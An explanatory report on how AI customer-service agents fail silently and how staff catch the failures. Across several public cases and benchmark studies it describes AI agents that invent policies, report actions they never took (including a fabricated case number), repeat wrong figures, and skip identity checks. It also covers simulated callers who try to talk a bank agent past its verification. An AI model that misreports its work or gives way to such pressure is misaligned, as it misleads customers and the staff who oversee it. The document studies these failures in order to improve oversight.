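# Human oversight of AI customer-service agents: what failures look like and how staff catch them

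## How AI customer-service agents work and where people check them

An AI customer-service agent is software that talks to a company's customers, in writing or by voice, and can act on their accounts, such as by looking up an order, issuing a refund or replacing a bank card. It relies on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write fluent replies. The company builds ordinary software around the model to fetch the customer's records, hold the company's rules and carry out the actions the model selects. Older chatbots followed scripts, but an AI agent composes its own replies and chooses its next step, which makes it more useful and its mistakes harder to foresee. Companies therefore have staff set its limits, watch it, review its work and take over when it fails.

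Some companies use the same language models more cautiously, in tools that draft replies for staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, distinguishes these tools from AI agents by who deals with the customer. With a suggestion tool, an employee makes the decisions and sends the messages, whereas an AI agent conducts the conversation and carries out the steps itself. This matters for oversight because staff with a suggestion tool can read every message before the customer does, while quite possibly nobody at the company ever reads a conversation that an AI agent handled.

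### How widely companies use them

Good counts of AI customer-service agents are scarce, partly because surveys tend to group them with simpler chatbots. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses had used AI in the previous twelve months, and 28.2% of those, or a little over 5% of all businesses, used virtual agents or chatbots.

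The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 22% at smaller companies. Only 9% of all respondents were scaling them in service operations, the category closest to customer support, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

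In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner in February and March 2026, reported by IT-Online, only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service, and 87% called access to a person essential where companies use generative AI. Yet spending on AI is growing quickly. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 heads of customer service in the spring, their AI spending had risen by 38% while their total budgets had grown by 2%. Klarna, the Swedish payments company whose assistant handled about two-thirds of its service chats in 2024, is far from typical.

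### One refund request, from message to closed case

In an invented example, a customer writes to an online shop to say that her $40 lamp arrived broken and she wants her money back.

The software first identifies the type of request. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system where a language model sorts each message into one of seven types, rewrites it as a search query and notes whether it needs special handling, such as a transfer to a person. If the model classifies a message about a broken lamp as a late delivery, every later step works on the wrong problem.

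Next, in a step called retrieval, the software searches the policy documents and account records and adds what it finds to the language model's input. This is necessary because the model has no built-in knowledge of the shop's current refund rules or what the customer bought. The search can bring up the wrong policy, or an old version of the right one. In a test by Wu and colleagues on 309 queries, the right help article appeared in the first 50 search results 97% of the time, but at the top of the ranked list only 56% of the time. Using a different language model changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one percentage point.

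With the documents in its input, the model chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question, take an action or pass the case to a person. Companies often have written procedures for staff making these choices. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) explains how Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, turns those procedures into ordered instructions for its AI agents. The model can still misread a correct rule. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to answer questions about a referral programme at the company T-Tech. In an example they constructed for *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, the rule provides for a *status update* within 96 hours, but the AI agent promises the customer her *bonus* in that time.

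If the model settles on a refund, it does not move the money itself. It writes out a structured request with the order number and the amount, and a separate program in the payment system executes that request. The refund can fail at this point, or go through for the wrong amount, or go through twice because the model repeated a request whose result looked unclear. Nubank's engineers design each action so that a repeated request has no further effect, and they instruct the AI agent to confirm an outcome only after the system has reported success. They also log every request and its result. Such a log is the system record: it shows what the company's systems actually did, whatever the AI agent told the customer. (Some deployed systems lack this stage. T-Tech's can look up a customer's records but cannot change them.)

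Finally, the AI agent writes that the refund is on its way, the customer thanks it or leaves, and the software marks the case as solved. This can happen even when no refund has gone out.

### Who does the checking, and when

A *supervisor* watches live conversations and can step in. A *reviewer* checks conversations after they end, often with the help of an automated grader. The grader is a language model that scores each conversation against a checklist. *Frontline staff* deal with customers directly, including those the AI agent passes on. One person may hold several of these jobs. At Alibaba, the employees who supervised the AI agent also answered their own chats.

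Somebody must also maintain the policy documents, because the AI agent has little else to rely on. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from replies that T-Tech's staff had written to customers against the documents and records open to the AI agent, and found full support for 75%. About half of the remaining claims involved missing or incomplete customer records, and others involved gaps in the written rules. Staff evidently knew, or could look up, a good deal that was unavailable to the AI agent. Managers seem to have noticed the problem, since 58% of the service leaders whom Gartner (2026) surveyed aim to train staff as knowledge management specialists.

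*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. In the lamp case, people have four chances to do this.

1. Before any conversation starts, the company sets limits. The shop might let the AI agent refund up to $50 and send larger claims to a person. Ordinary code can enforce such a limit whatever the model writes, and in the system of Wu and colleagues code caps the number of clarifying questions and applies the rules for passing cases to staff. But a limit covers only what somebody thought of, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an AI agent might take.
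2. While the conversation is going on, a supervisor can watch it. The decision that a case needs a human is an *escalation*, and software, a person or the customer can make it. If a person then replaces the AI agent in the live conversation, that is a *takeover*. A supervisor who acts in time can stop a wrong refund before it happens, but has little reason to open a chat in which everyone sounds content.
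3. After the conversation, a reviewer can read it. T-Tech's reviewers recorded errors in 12% of the 13,615 consultations they checked soon after launch. (Serious errors were much rarer, at 0.7% in an earlier sample of 722.) A reviewer who sees only the chat about the lamp will find a polite promise of a refund, and needs the system record to discover that the shop never paid.
4. Days or weeks later, the customer may come back. She looks at her bank account, finds no $40 and writes again, and this time a member of the frontline staff may pick up the case. Her return can expose an error that got past everybody else, provided that she notices the missing money and can be bothered to complain. Had the AI agent wrongly told her that the shop does not refund broken lamps, she might just have believed it.

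### Four measures, one set of conversations

Few companies can read every conversation, so managers rely on summary figures. Suppose an AI agent has 100 conversations (the numbers are invented). In 80 of them, the customer never reaches a person. Of those 80, 30 write something like "thanks, that helped", 40 leave without replying after getting an answer, and 10 leave when the AI agent asks them a question. Staff take the other 20 conversations. Ten customers fill in the survey. Within seven days, 25 of the 100 customers return with the same problem, and 18 of those 25 had either said thanks or left without replying after getting an answer.

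| Measure | What the company counts | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Conversations that end without reaching a person | 80% |
| Resolution rate, if silence counts | Cases with an answer and no further request | 70% |
| Resolution rate, if the customer must confirm | Cases in which the customer said the answer helped | 30% |
| Satisfaction score | Average mark from the 10 who filled in the survey | 4.3 out of 5 |
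| Repeat contact | Customers who return about the same problem within seven days | 25% |

Angselius Schönbeck argues in *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* that containment measures whether customers "gave up trying to reach a human". The ten people who left in the middle of the invented conversations count as contained, so containment is not a success rate, though it is easy to mistake for one.

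The resolution rate is closer to what a manager wants to know, but it depends heavily on how the company counts customers who leave without replying. Intercom, which sells an AI agent called Fin and charges $0.99 per resolution, counts a "confirmed" resolution when the customer says the answer helped and an "assumed" one when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more. Under these rules, a customer who leaves in frustration counts as an assumed resolution, and the company that bought Fin pays for it. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. In the invented example, Intercom's rule would initially give a resolution rate of 70%, although only 52 of those 70 customers stayed away for the week.

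Satisfaction scores come from the few people who answer surveys, and a company can raise them without improving the AI agent. Gupta and colleagues write that if the agent hands difficult cases and angry customers to staff, its satisfaction score tends to rise, but the share of problems it solves alone falls.

Repeat contact is the hardest of the four measures to make look better than it should, but it is noisy. At Alibaba, 43% of all chats in the study led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and people had handled the great majority of those chats from start to finish. A high rate therefore shows nothing about an AI agent's performance until someone compares it with the rate for similar cases the agent didn't handle.

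In one such comparison at T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues randomly assigned customers to the new AI agent or the company's older scripted bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. The AI agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a person, against 63.3% for the bot. Its repeat-contact rate within 48 hours was 28.9%, against 34.1% for the bot, but rose to 39.8% over five days. Its average satisfaction score was 4.38 out of 5, against the bot's 4.45, a difference within the range of chance, and customers rated fewer than 9% of its conversations. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the AI agent's conversations that they examined, against 25.9% of the bot's. The AI agent clearly did better, but a manager who looked only at the 80.8% closure rate would be unlikely to guess that more than a quarter of contacts led to another within two days.

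### Silent failure

In the lamp example, the AI agent tells the customer that her $40 refund is on its way, but the payment system contains no refund. She says thanks and gives five stars. The conversation counts as contained, resolved and satisfactory, and it won't count as a repeat contact unless she checks her account and contacts the company again within the week. This is a *silent failure*, an error that raises no alarm because the customer gets a fluent reply and the company records the case as solved.

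Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured one kind of failure, "false success", in which an AI agent claims to have completed an action but the database shows it did not. In 9,876 simulated conversations from a public test of customer-service tasks, false success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, or roughly one in ten of all conversations in each. It made up only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Because the customers were simulated, these rates are a poor guide to how often a live service fails, but they suggest the problem deserves attention. The rates also exclude wrong explanations, such as a misstated refund policy, because these leave no missing entry in the database.

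## What failures look like when the conversation seems fine

An employee who doesn't know the answer usually shows it by hesitating, putting the customer on hold or asking a colleague. The customer can hear that the answer is shaky, and a supervisor who is listening may notice too. A language model has learned to write replies that read well, and its wrong replies read as well as its right ones. Companies also have some incentive to keep its replies sounding confident. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, an AI agent that hedges looks like a failure to anyone measuring resolution rates.

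When an AI agent looks something up, the program it queries often returns the same "OK" code and empty list whether it found no matching record or failed to understand the request. Suppose the agent searches for a customer's "shipped" orders, but the shop's database uses the word "dispatched". The list comes back empty, and the agent tells the customer that she has no orders on the way. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) tested twelve language models on ordinary tasks that involved lookups of this kind, though not specifically in customer service. The models noticed the failure in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did, and in 12% they made up a figure. Listing the permitted words in the formal description of the lookup reduced failures from 88 out of 88 to none out of 89.

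The customer's reaction doesn't help much either. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines invisible failures as those the user does not catch, and notes that the user may even thank the AI. A customer who says thanks is responding to the message, since she cannot see the payment system or the rulebook behind it. If she then makes no further request, counting rules like Intercom's record the case as a resolution, even if the AI failed.

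What would give the error away depends on what exactly is wrong.

### Invented policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct rule, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

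Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee quoted a fare of about CA$380 each way. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the two discussed applying afterwards, so the call did not expose the error, which came out only when Moffatt asked for the money. In February 2023, after months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat, and a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

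The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. That description was the tribunal's, though news reports often attribute it to the airline. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

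Air Canada's better argument was that the customer could have found the correct rule with one click. The tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check one part against the other. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced the relevant text. The tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

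A commentary in Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada decision did not come from a court, which may limit its weight. Air Canada also didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the one in use in November 2022 may well have been an older, scripted one. The tribunal thought this irrelevant to liability, since a company is responsible for both its static pages and its chatbot. But the uncertainty makes the case a better guide to who is liable for a wrong answer than to how language models go wrong.

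In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a coding tool, found that the software logged them out whenever they switched devices. They wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied by email that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that there was no such policy and that Sam was an AI system. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug.

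This was worse than an ordinary wrong answer because the users had been reporting a fault. The AI system explained the fault as a rule, so their bug reports looked like questions that had been answered. A manager who skimmed such emails would have seen customers asking about logins and getting courteous explanations. Nothing would have alerted the people who could have fixed the bug until users compared notes online, and by then some were reportedly cancelling their subscriptions.

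Invented rules also turn up in controlled tests. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had three language models serve simulated airline and retail customers. One model told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that was not in the airline's rules. It also told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be changed, as the rules say, but left out an exception for cabin upgrades. A reviewer could catch the invented window by searching the policy documents for it. The missing exception is harder to catch because the documents support what the model said about ticket changes, so the reviewer has to know that the exception exists.

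### Confirming someone else's mistake

Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, announced a price rise of "a few dollars" in 2026. Because of a typing error, one customer's email listed the change as $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, which implied a rise from $1.38 to $2.90 a roll. The new price was actually $69.50 for 48 rolls, or $1.45 a roll, an increase of about 5%.

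*Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, July 2026) describes a customer who wrote back to a company to ask about a change to their subscription. The company's AI agent replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls at $69.50, and apologised for the unclear messaging. The agent sent the reply in the name of the "Customer Happiness Team". The company later sent a correction and shut the agent down.

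Neither article explains where the AI agent got its figure. If it had only the earlier email, its answer matched everything it could check, and a reviewer who compared the two messages would have found them consistent. The customer spotted the error and queried it, but the AI agent apologised and repeated the wrong figure without consulting the price list again. CXM recommends that an AI agent respond to any such dispute by rechecking the source system, and hand the conversation to a person if it can't. The article adds that most quality checks test whether the first answer is right, and fewer test what happens when the customer pushes back.

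The error may also start with the customer, who may be mistaken or lying. Cao and colleagues describe a simulated conversation in which a customer with a delayed flight claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation. The AI agent looks up her profile, which lists her as a regular member, but never corrects her. When she asks for an escalation, it writes a hand-over note that describes her as a Gold member and asks staff to consider an exception. τ-bench, a standard public benchmark, gave this conversation full marks because it checked only that the AI agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged.

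Escalation is supposed to be a safeguard, but in this case it would pass the error on. An employee who reads the note will reasonably assume that the AI agent checked the customer's status, because it did. She is best placed to catch the mistake because she can also see the customer's profile, but she has to look at it instead of relying on the summary. That takes time, which the summary is largely meant to save.

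### Claiming an action that never happened

In April 2026 Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes outdoor videos, needed to change the name of his Facebook page to his legal name to get paid. He told KIRO 7, a television station in Washington State, that Meta's AI support agent led him in circles for days. When he asked whether it was really escalating his case, it said it was, promised a reply from a person and gave him a case number. He then asked whether it had made the ticket up. It answered that it had generated a fake case number "to play along" and offered to try creating a real one.

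That confession is weak evidence because it is more text from the same model, in reply to a leading question, and language models readily agree with what a customer suggests. Only a search of Meta's ticket system could settle whether a ticket existed, and Meta did not answer the station's three requests for comment. Still, the problem lasted about a month, and Meta fixed it while KIRO 7 was interviewing Fisk Bennett, which is consistent with nobody having received his case before then.

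Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the station that such behaviour is unsurprising in a system built to satisfy people. By that standard, a made-up ticket number is a valid solution if it satisfies the customer. She was speaking about chatbots in general and had no inside knowledge of Meta's system.

Advani found this "false success" in about half of the failed airline and retail conversations in a simulation. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a test in which eleven voice systems answered 3,300 simulated phone calls to a fictional bank. At least 27 of the 1,290 failed checks, or about 2%, were clear mismatches between what the AI agent said and what it did. In 14 of these, the log contained nothing to support the agent's claim. One AI agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card replacement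 and ordered a new one, but it had only placed the order.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies counted. Advani compared completion claims with the state of the database. Meyer and colleagues read the written explanations of calls that had already failed some other test and counted only those that explicitly described a mismatch, so their 27 is a minimum. Advani also found false success more often on easier tasks, where AI agents claimed completion after very little work. A company that reviews mainly its difficult cases would therefore be checking the ones where false success is less common.

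Companies that build language models test them for false claims of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the documents it publishes about its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the faults of GPT-5.6 in coding work. The paper also points out that someone can check whether an AI agent did what it claims just by reading its log, whereas judging whether it has misstated a fact about the world requires knowing the fact.

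So a made-up action should be the easiest of these failures to catch, as long as someone compares the conversation with the system record and the record includes the result of the action as well as the request. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a simulated airline conversation in which the AI agent cancelled a booking correctly and got full marks, but never looked the booking up again to make sure. If the cancellation had failed without an error message, the agent would still have reported success.

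### Passing on the wrong figure as an offer

In 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his 2021 X3, which needed repairs. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of $27,162.79, the amount he still owed on the car loan. He asked for $28,500. Quinn called that reasonable and suggested they "lock in" the deal that afternoon. Then a sales representative phoned to say that Quinn was an AI chatbot, that it had made a mistake, and that the real offer was about $20,000. These details come from Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which draws on reporting by the Canadian broadcaster CBC.

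The dealership's sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, said Quinn's job was only to relay offers made by staff. Quinn had mistaken the loan balance for the buy-back price after an employee's miscommunication. After CBC contacted the dealership, it honoured the $27,162.79 offer. It has since decided that only employees will present such offers.

The figure in this conversation was real, unlike Cursor's made-up policy, and correct to the cent, so a reviewer who searched the customer's file for it would have found it under another heading. The clues were that it exactly matched the loan balance and was several thousand dollars more than the dealership was willing to pay. Only someone who buys used cars would see that at a glance, and an employee did spot the problem, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). Luckily for the dealership, the deal required an appointment,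 which gave an employee a chance to look at it before any money moved.

Cao and colleagues found smaller slips of this sort in their airline conversations. One AI agent charged a customer $209 after she had agreed to $69, and another time quoted a total of $282 when the prices it had looked up came to $542. A different model told a passenger that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., which would have meant a six-hour wait at the airport. In each case the final booking matched the one the benchmark required, so the AI agent got full marks.

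Must a company keep a promise that its AI agent had no permission to make? BMW Toronto kept one voluntarily, and *Moffatt* dealt with misleading information, which is somewhat different from an offer. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should apply the old doctrine of apparent authority. Courts would then ask what the company led a reasonable customer to believe its representative could do, whatever the representative's actual instructions were. A customer who gets texts from a named contact at the dealership, with a price and an appointment, would seem to have a good case.

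The doctrine applies only if the customer's belief is reasonable. Hinojosa discusses a Reddit post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount on an order worth thousands of pounds. The business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and Hinojosa regards this as the easier case to resolve because of how the customer behaved. Hinojosa is arguing for what courts should do, and cites only one ruling in support, *Moffatt*, which rested on other grounds. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that it can always take back a wrong figure.

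### Answering correctly from an outdated document

Suppose that the lamp shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 on 1 March, and nobody removes the old help page from the collection that the AI agent searches. On 10 March a customer asks how long she has to return a lamp. The software retrieves the old page, and the AI agent tells her 60 days. She is pleased and closes the chat. A reviewer or an automated grader who compares the answer with the retrieved page will find that they match. The problem appears when she posts the lamp back on day 45 and an employee at the returns desk refuses it.

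When an AI agent answers from an outdated policy page, almost nothing in the conversation shows the error. Staff can spot it from the date on the page, or from a run of customers who all insist, some weeks after a change, that the company told them the old rule. Frontline staff will meet those customers first. If they assume each one misremembered, the outdated page will stay in place.

Good public examples are hard to find, perhaps because a company can easily pass such errors off as misunderstandings. In the closest example, Olive, the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling shoppers about its "mother" in early 2026. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, discusses the episode in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). The company's comments suggest that the remarks came from scripts several years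 old, which probably ran whenever a shopper typed something that looked like a date of birth. Woolworths removed the scripts after feedback from customers.

Testing also turned up wrong prices for basic items. Gal thinks, based on how language models work, that a weak connection to current price data could explain them, but Woolworths has not confirmed this. If Gal is right, the wrong prices and the strange remarks had similar causes. Customers would easily recognize the software's remarks about having a mother as false, but they would be much less likely to notice a wrong price because an outdated price looks like any other.

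A company can find some of these errors before customers complain. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement page, and anyone who compared the two would have noticed before Moffatt did.

### Reaching the right result without a required check

An AI agent can fail even when the customer gets what they asked for and the system record matches what the agent told them. Suppose a customer phones an American bank to dispute a payment he never authorised. If the bank requires him to confirm the dispute in writing, federal rules oblige it to tell him so during the call and give him the address. An AI agent can file the dispute correctly but leave this out, so the customer hangs up satisfied and unaware that he still has to write to the bank.

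Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *CXBench* to introduce a test of how often it happens. They wrote 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and had seven language models handle each task with a simulated customer. For every run, they checked separately whether the result was right and whether the AI agent had followed the required steps. The steps came from 53 rules they drew up from published regulations and ordinary company procedures.

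Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right result. Only 116 of those also followed the required steps, so 80% of the apparent successes contained a violation. The gap was widest in banking, where the AI agents got the right result in 94% of runs but also followed the required steps in only 6%. In telecommunications and utilities, 26% of runs did both. One AI agent filed an insurance request with every detail correct, but never checked whether the person reporting the claim was authorized to do so.

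The 80% violation rate is high partly because a run counts as a violation if it fails a single item, however minor. In 47 of the 466 runs with hidden violations, the AI agent broke a rule that it must read the policy summary before checking the caller's authority. That rule came from company procedure, not law. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the researchers had turned regulations into checks.

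The grading seems reasonably sound. Yu and colleagues used software to check the order of events and a language model to grade the wording. A human expert reviewed 120 of the runs and agreed with 83 of the 87 failures the model had found, but would also have failed 10 of the 33 runs it had passed. This suggests the model was, if anything, too lenient, although the researchers had used those same runs to adjust it. When they regraded most of the runs with a newer model, the share that passed both tests rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

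Cao and colleagues asked a similar question about τ-bench and found violations in 27% of the successes for GPT-5, the best language model, and 78% for Mistral-Large-3, the worst. They counted misstated facts, ignored instructions and unanswered questions as well as skipped checks, so their figures cover several of the failures described above. The researchers read all 131 suspect airline conversations themselves and confirmed about 94% as real violations.

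The most dangerous checks to skip are those that confirm the customer's identity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts it as a violation when an AI agent opens an account based on a name alone, leaves out a required security question or accepts weaker identification than the policy demands. If the caller is honest, the skipped check does no harm. She gets her new bank card, the case closes, and the shorter call slightly improves the company's figures. But an impostor can get a bank card the same way, and the call will be just as pleasant.

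Meyer and colleagues tested this with callers who tried to get around a fictional bank's identity check. Before the AI agent may discuss an account, the caller has to give the last four digits of a card, a name, and the address or phone number on file. Crude attacks almost never worked. A caller who claimed a branch manager's authority to skip the check failed in all 33 calls. But when callers who had failed the check asked which detail was wrong, the AI agents handled it properly in only 13 of 33 calls. When callers tried to get the agent to reveal the name or address on file, it did so properly in only 11 of 33. An AI agent that refuses to touch the account but mentions that the address didn't match has told an impostor what to correct next time. This looks like a successful refusal in the bank's database because nothing there has changed.

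The same bank requires its AI agent to offer to freeze a lost card before ordering a replacement. When the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, the AI agents followed the procedure in 1 of 33 calls.

All these customers were simulated, and the researchers chose many of the situations because they were difficult, so the percentages don't apply to a live service. But in a live service, too, a correct final result is poor evidence that the agent followed the correct procedure. To find the missing step, a reviewer has to read the log in order and know what it should contain. Customers can rarely help, because most don't know which questions their bank was supposed to ask.

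### Keeping a customer who should have reached a person

Fisk Bennett's conversation had a second failure besides the invented case number. He had asked for a phone call or an email from a person and, after dozens of messages, had received neither. Charlie Mitchell suggests that Meta's AI agent was unable to transfer him, and blames companies that put containment ahead of good support. If he is right, better wording would not have helped, because even an honest agent could only have told Bennett that it had no way to reach anyone.

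Customers can also leave quietly and still count towards the containment rate. Melanie Warrick, the co-founder of a healthcare company, told Goldman she had reported a persistent error to Cursor and received the same canned, probably AI-generated reply several times. She stopped using the feature. Each reply may well have counted as an answer, and many companies would treat her silence after the last one as a resolution.

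KIRO 7 also advises its audience to try to reach a person by threatening to cancel, raising a billing dispute or showing frustration. Jaques told the station that companies probably use software to detect angry customers and those about to leave. If the advice works, a calm customer with a serious problem would be less likely to reach a person than a rude customer with a trivial one, and the calm customer's conversation would also look better to anyone who reviewed it.

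Promised transfers can fail too. In several of the conversations that Cao and colleagues read, the customer agreed to a transfer but the AI agent never made it, although in some of these the simulation had ended too early. A supervisor can often notice this problem in time to act, because the customer keeps rephrasing the same request or asks more than once for a human. Otherwise, whichever employee picks up the phone when the customer gets through another way has to deal with it.

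### How the public cases came to light

Moffatt kept a screenshot and filed a claim. Cursor's users compared their experiences on Reddit and Hacker News, and the news covered what happened to customers of Who Gives A Crap, Meta and BMW Toronto. These failures became public because somebody protested, so they cannot show how common such failures are, and they may not be typical. Reporters are more likely to cover a price that doubles than one that is off by three dollars, and customers can protest only about errors they see.

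Errors in the customer's favour are probably the most under-reported. In one simulated conversation from Cao and colleagues, an AI agent offered a $100 certificate to a passenger who was not entitled to it, and few real passengers would complain about that. BMW Toronto's mistake also favoured the customer, and it became public only because the dealership tried to withdraw the offer.

Surveys don't reveal silent failures, because a customer who believes a false answer will report a good experience. In a Qualtrics survey of 20,000 people, nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, according to KIRO 7, but that figure would miss customers who were satisfied with a false answer. Someone has to look for these failures, and who should do it depends on the failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analysed one running system and found that the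 best detector was a human reading the output.

| Failure | Tell-tale sign | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | Customers quote a rule that the policy documents do not contain | Frontline staff who know the rules |
| Confirming a mistake | The customer disputes a fact and the AI agent repeats it without a new lookup | A supervisor during the chat, or the employee who receives the case and opens the customer's record |
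| Claiming an action that never happened | The system record has no matching entry | A reviewer with access to the system record; later, the customer |
| Wrong figure as an offer | The amount matches some other number on file, or is far from the usual price | An employee who handles such deals |
| Outdated document | After a rule changes, several customers insist on the old one | Frontline staff, and whoever maintains the documents |
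| Skipped check | The log contains the action but not the step that should come before it | A reviewer who reads the whole log in order |
| Customer kept from a person | The customer repeats the request or keeps asking for a human | A supervisor during the chat, or the employee who eventually takes the call |

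## What Klarna's performance figures show and leave out

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, and its customers write in about due dates, refunds, returns and parcels that never arrived. Since early 2024 an AI agent, which the company calls its assistant, has taken most of those chats. Other companies were soon asking how to get "the Klarna customer support thing", according to the introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 podcast episode. (Sequoia, an investment firm, owns shares in both Klarna and OpenAI, whose language model the assistant uses.)

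Klarna chose which figures to publish, and nearly all of them are flattering. They may well be accurate, but most would look much the same if the assistant were also giving a fair number of customers wrong answers.

### From launch to the latest results

The assistant grew out of a tool for staff. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Sequoia Capital that one team had built a program to help employees settle disputes, such as when a customer says a parcel never came and the shop says it was sent. The team soon cleared a long-standing backlog, and Klarna then tried letting the AI answer customers directly. Customers were always supposed to know whether they were talking to AI, but in early tests a bug broke this rule in a few thousand conversations. Siemiatkowski said the company read those transcripts, concluded that the AI was doing very well, and became less nervous about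 a launch.

The bug gave Klarna something close to a blind test, since customers who don't know they are talking to AI can't rate it lower for being AI. But the transcripts alone couldn't show whether a promised refund arrived.

Klarna published its first results on 27 February 2024, a month after the launch. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting the partnership, lists them:

- 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats
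- work equal to that of 700 full-time staff
- customer satisfaction "on par" with that for staff
- 25% fewer repeat inquiries, which Klarna put down to more accurate handling of customers' problems
- problems resolved in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 minutes before
- an estimated $40 million improvement in profit in 2024

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports the remark and his plan for a pilot in which freelance staff choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Klarna spokesperson Clare Nordstrom told the trade publication CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. Nordstrom added that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had dropped by 25% since the launch.

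Those two percentages seem to match Klarna's earlier figures. A fall from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%, and the 25% is the figure from the first month. Either the assistant was performing almost exactly as it had at launch, or Klarna was quoting its old results.

On its earnings call in November 2025, Klarna (2025) put the assistant's work at about 853 full-time jobs and the saving at $60 million.

Klarna's 2026 results releases contain no newer figure for the assistant. In February, Klarna (2026) credited AI with raising productivity across the company and reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since 2022. Klarna (2026) reported spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter, up from $51 million a year earlier, and $54 million in the third quarter, up from $53 million.

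Klarna announced a second product with almost the same name on the day of its third-quarter results. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) describes a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products. The assistant had only a waiting list at that point, so none of the figures above are about it.

### What the two-thirds share counts

If 2.3 million conversations were two-thirds of the total, Klarna had about 3.45 million service chats in that first month. Klarna claimed only that the assistant had the 2.3 million conversations, and did not say how many of them went on to a member of staff, so the two-thirds figure is not a measure of how many customers' problems the assistant solved.

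The assistant seems to have passed cases to staff readily. Gergely Orosz tested it for *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), an article in The Pragmatic Engineer, his newsletter for software engineers. It transferred him to a person almost as soon as he first tried to talk about something other than shopping. If Klarna counts such a chat as one of the assistant's, the two-thirds figure includes problems that staff solved. If it doesn't, the figure is closer to a containment rate and includes customers who gave up.

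A third possibility is that the published two-thirds share mainly shows how many customers were willing to let the assistant try. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that about 30% of customers did not use the assistant, which leaves 70%, close to the published share. The most common reason was that they began by typing "Agent" to ask for a person. He thought most of them had simply had bad experiences with older chatbots.

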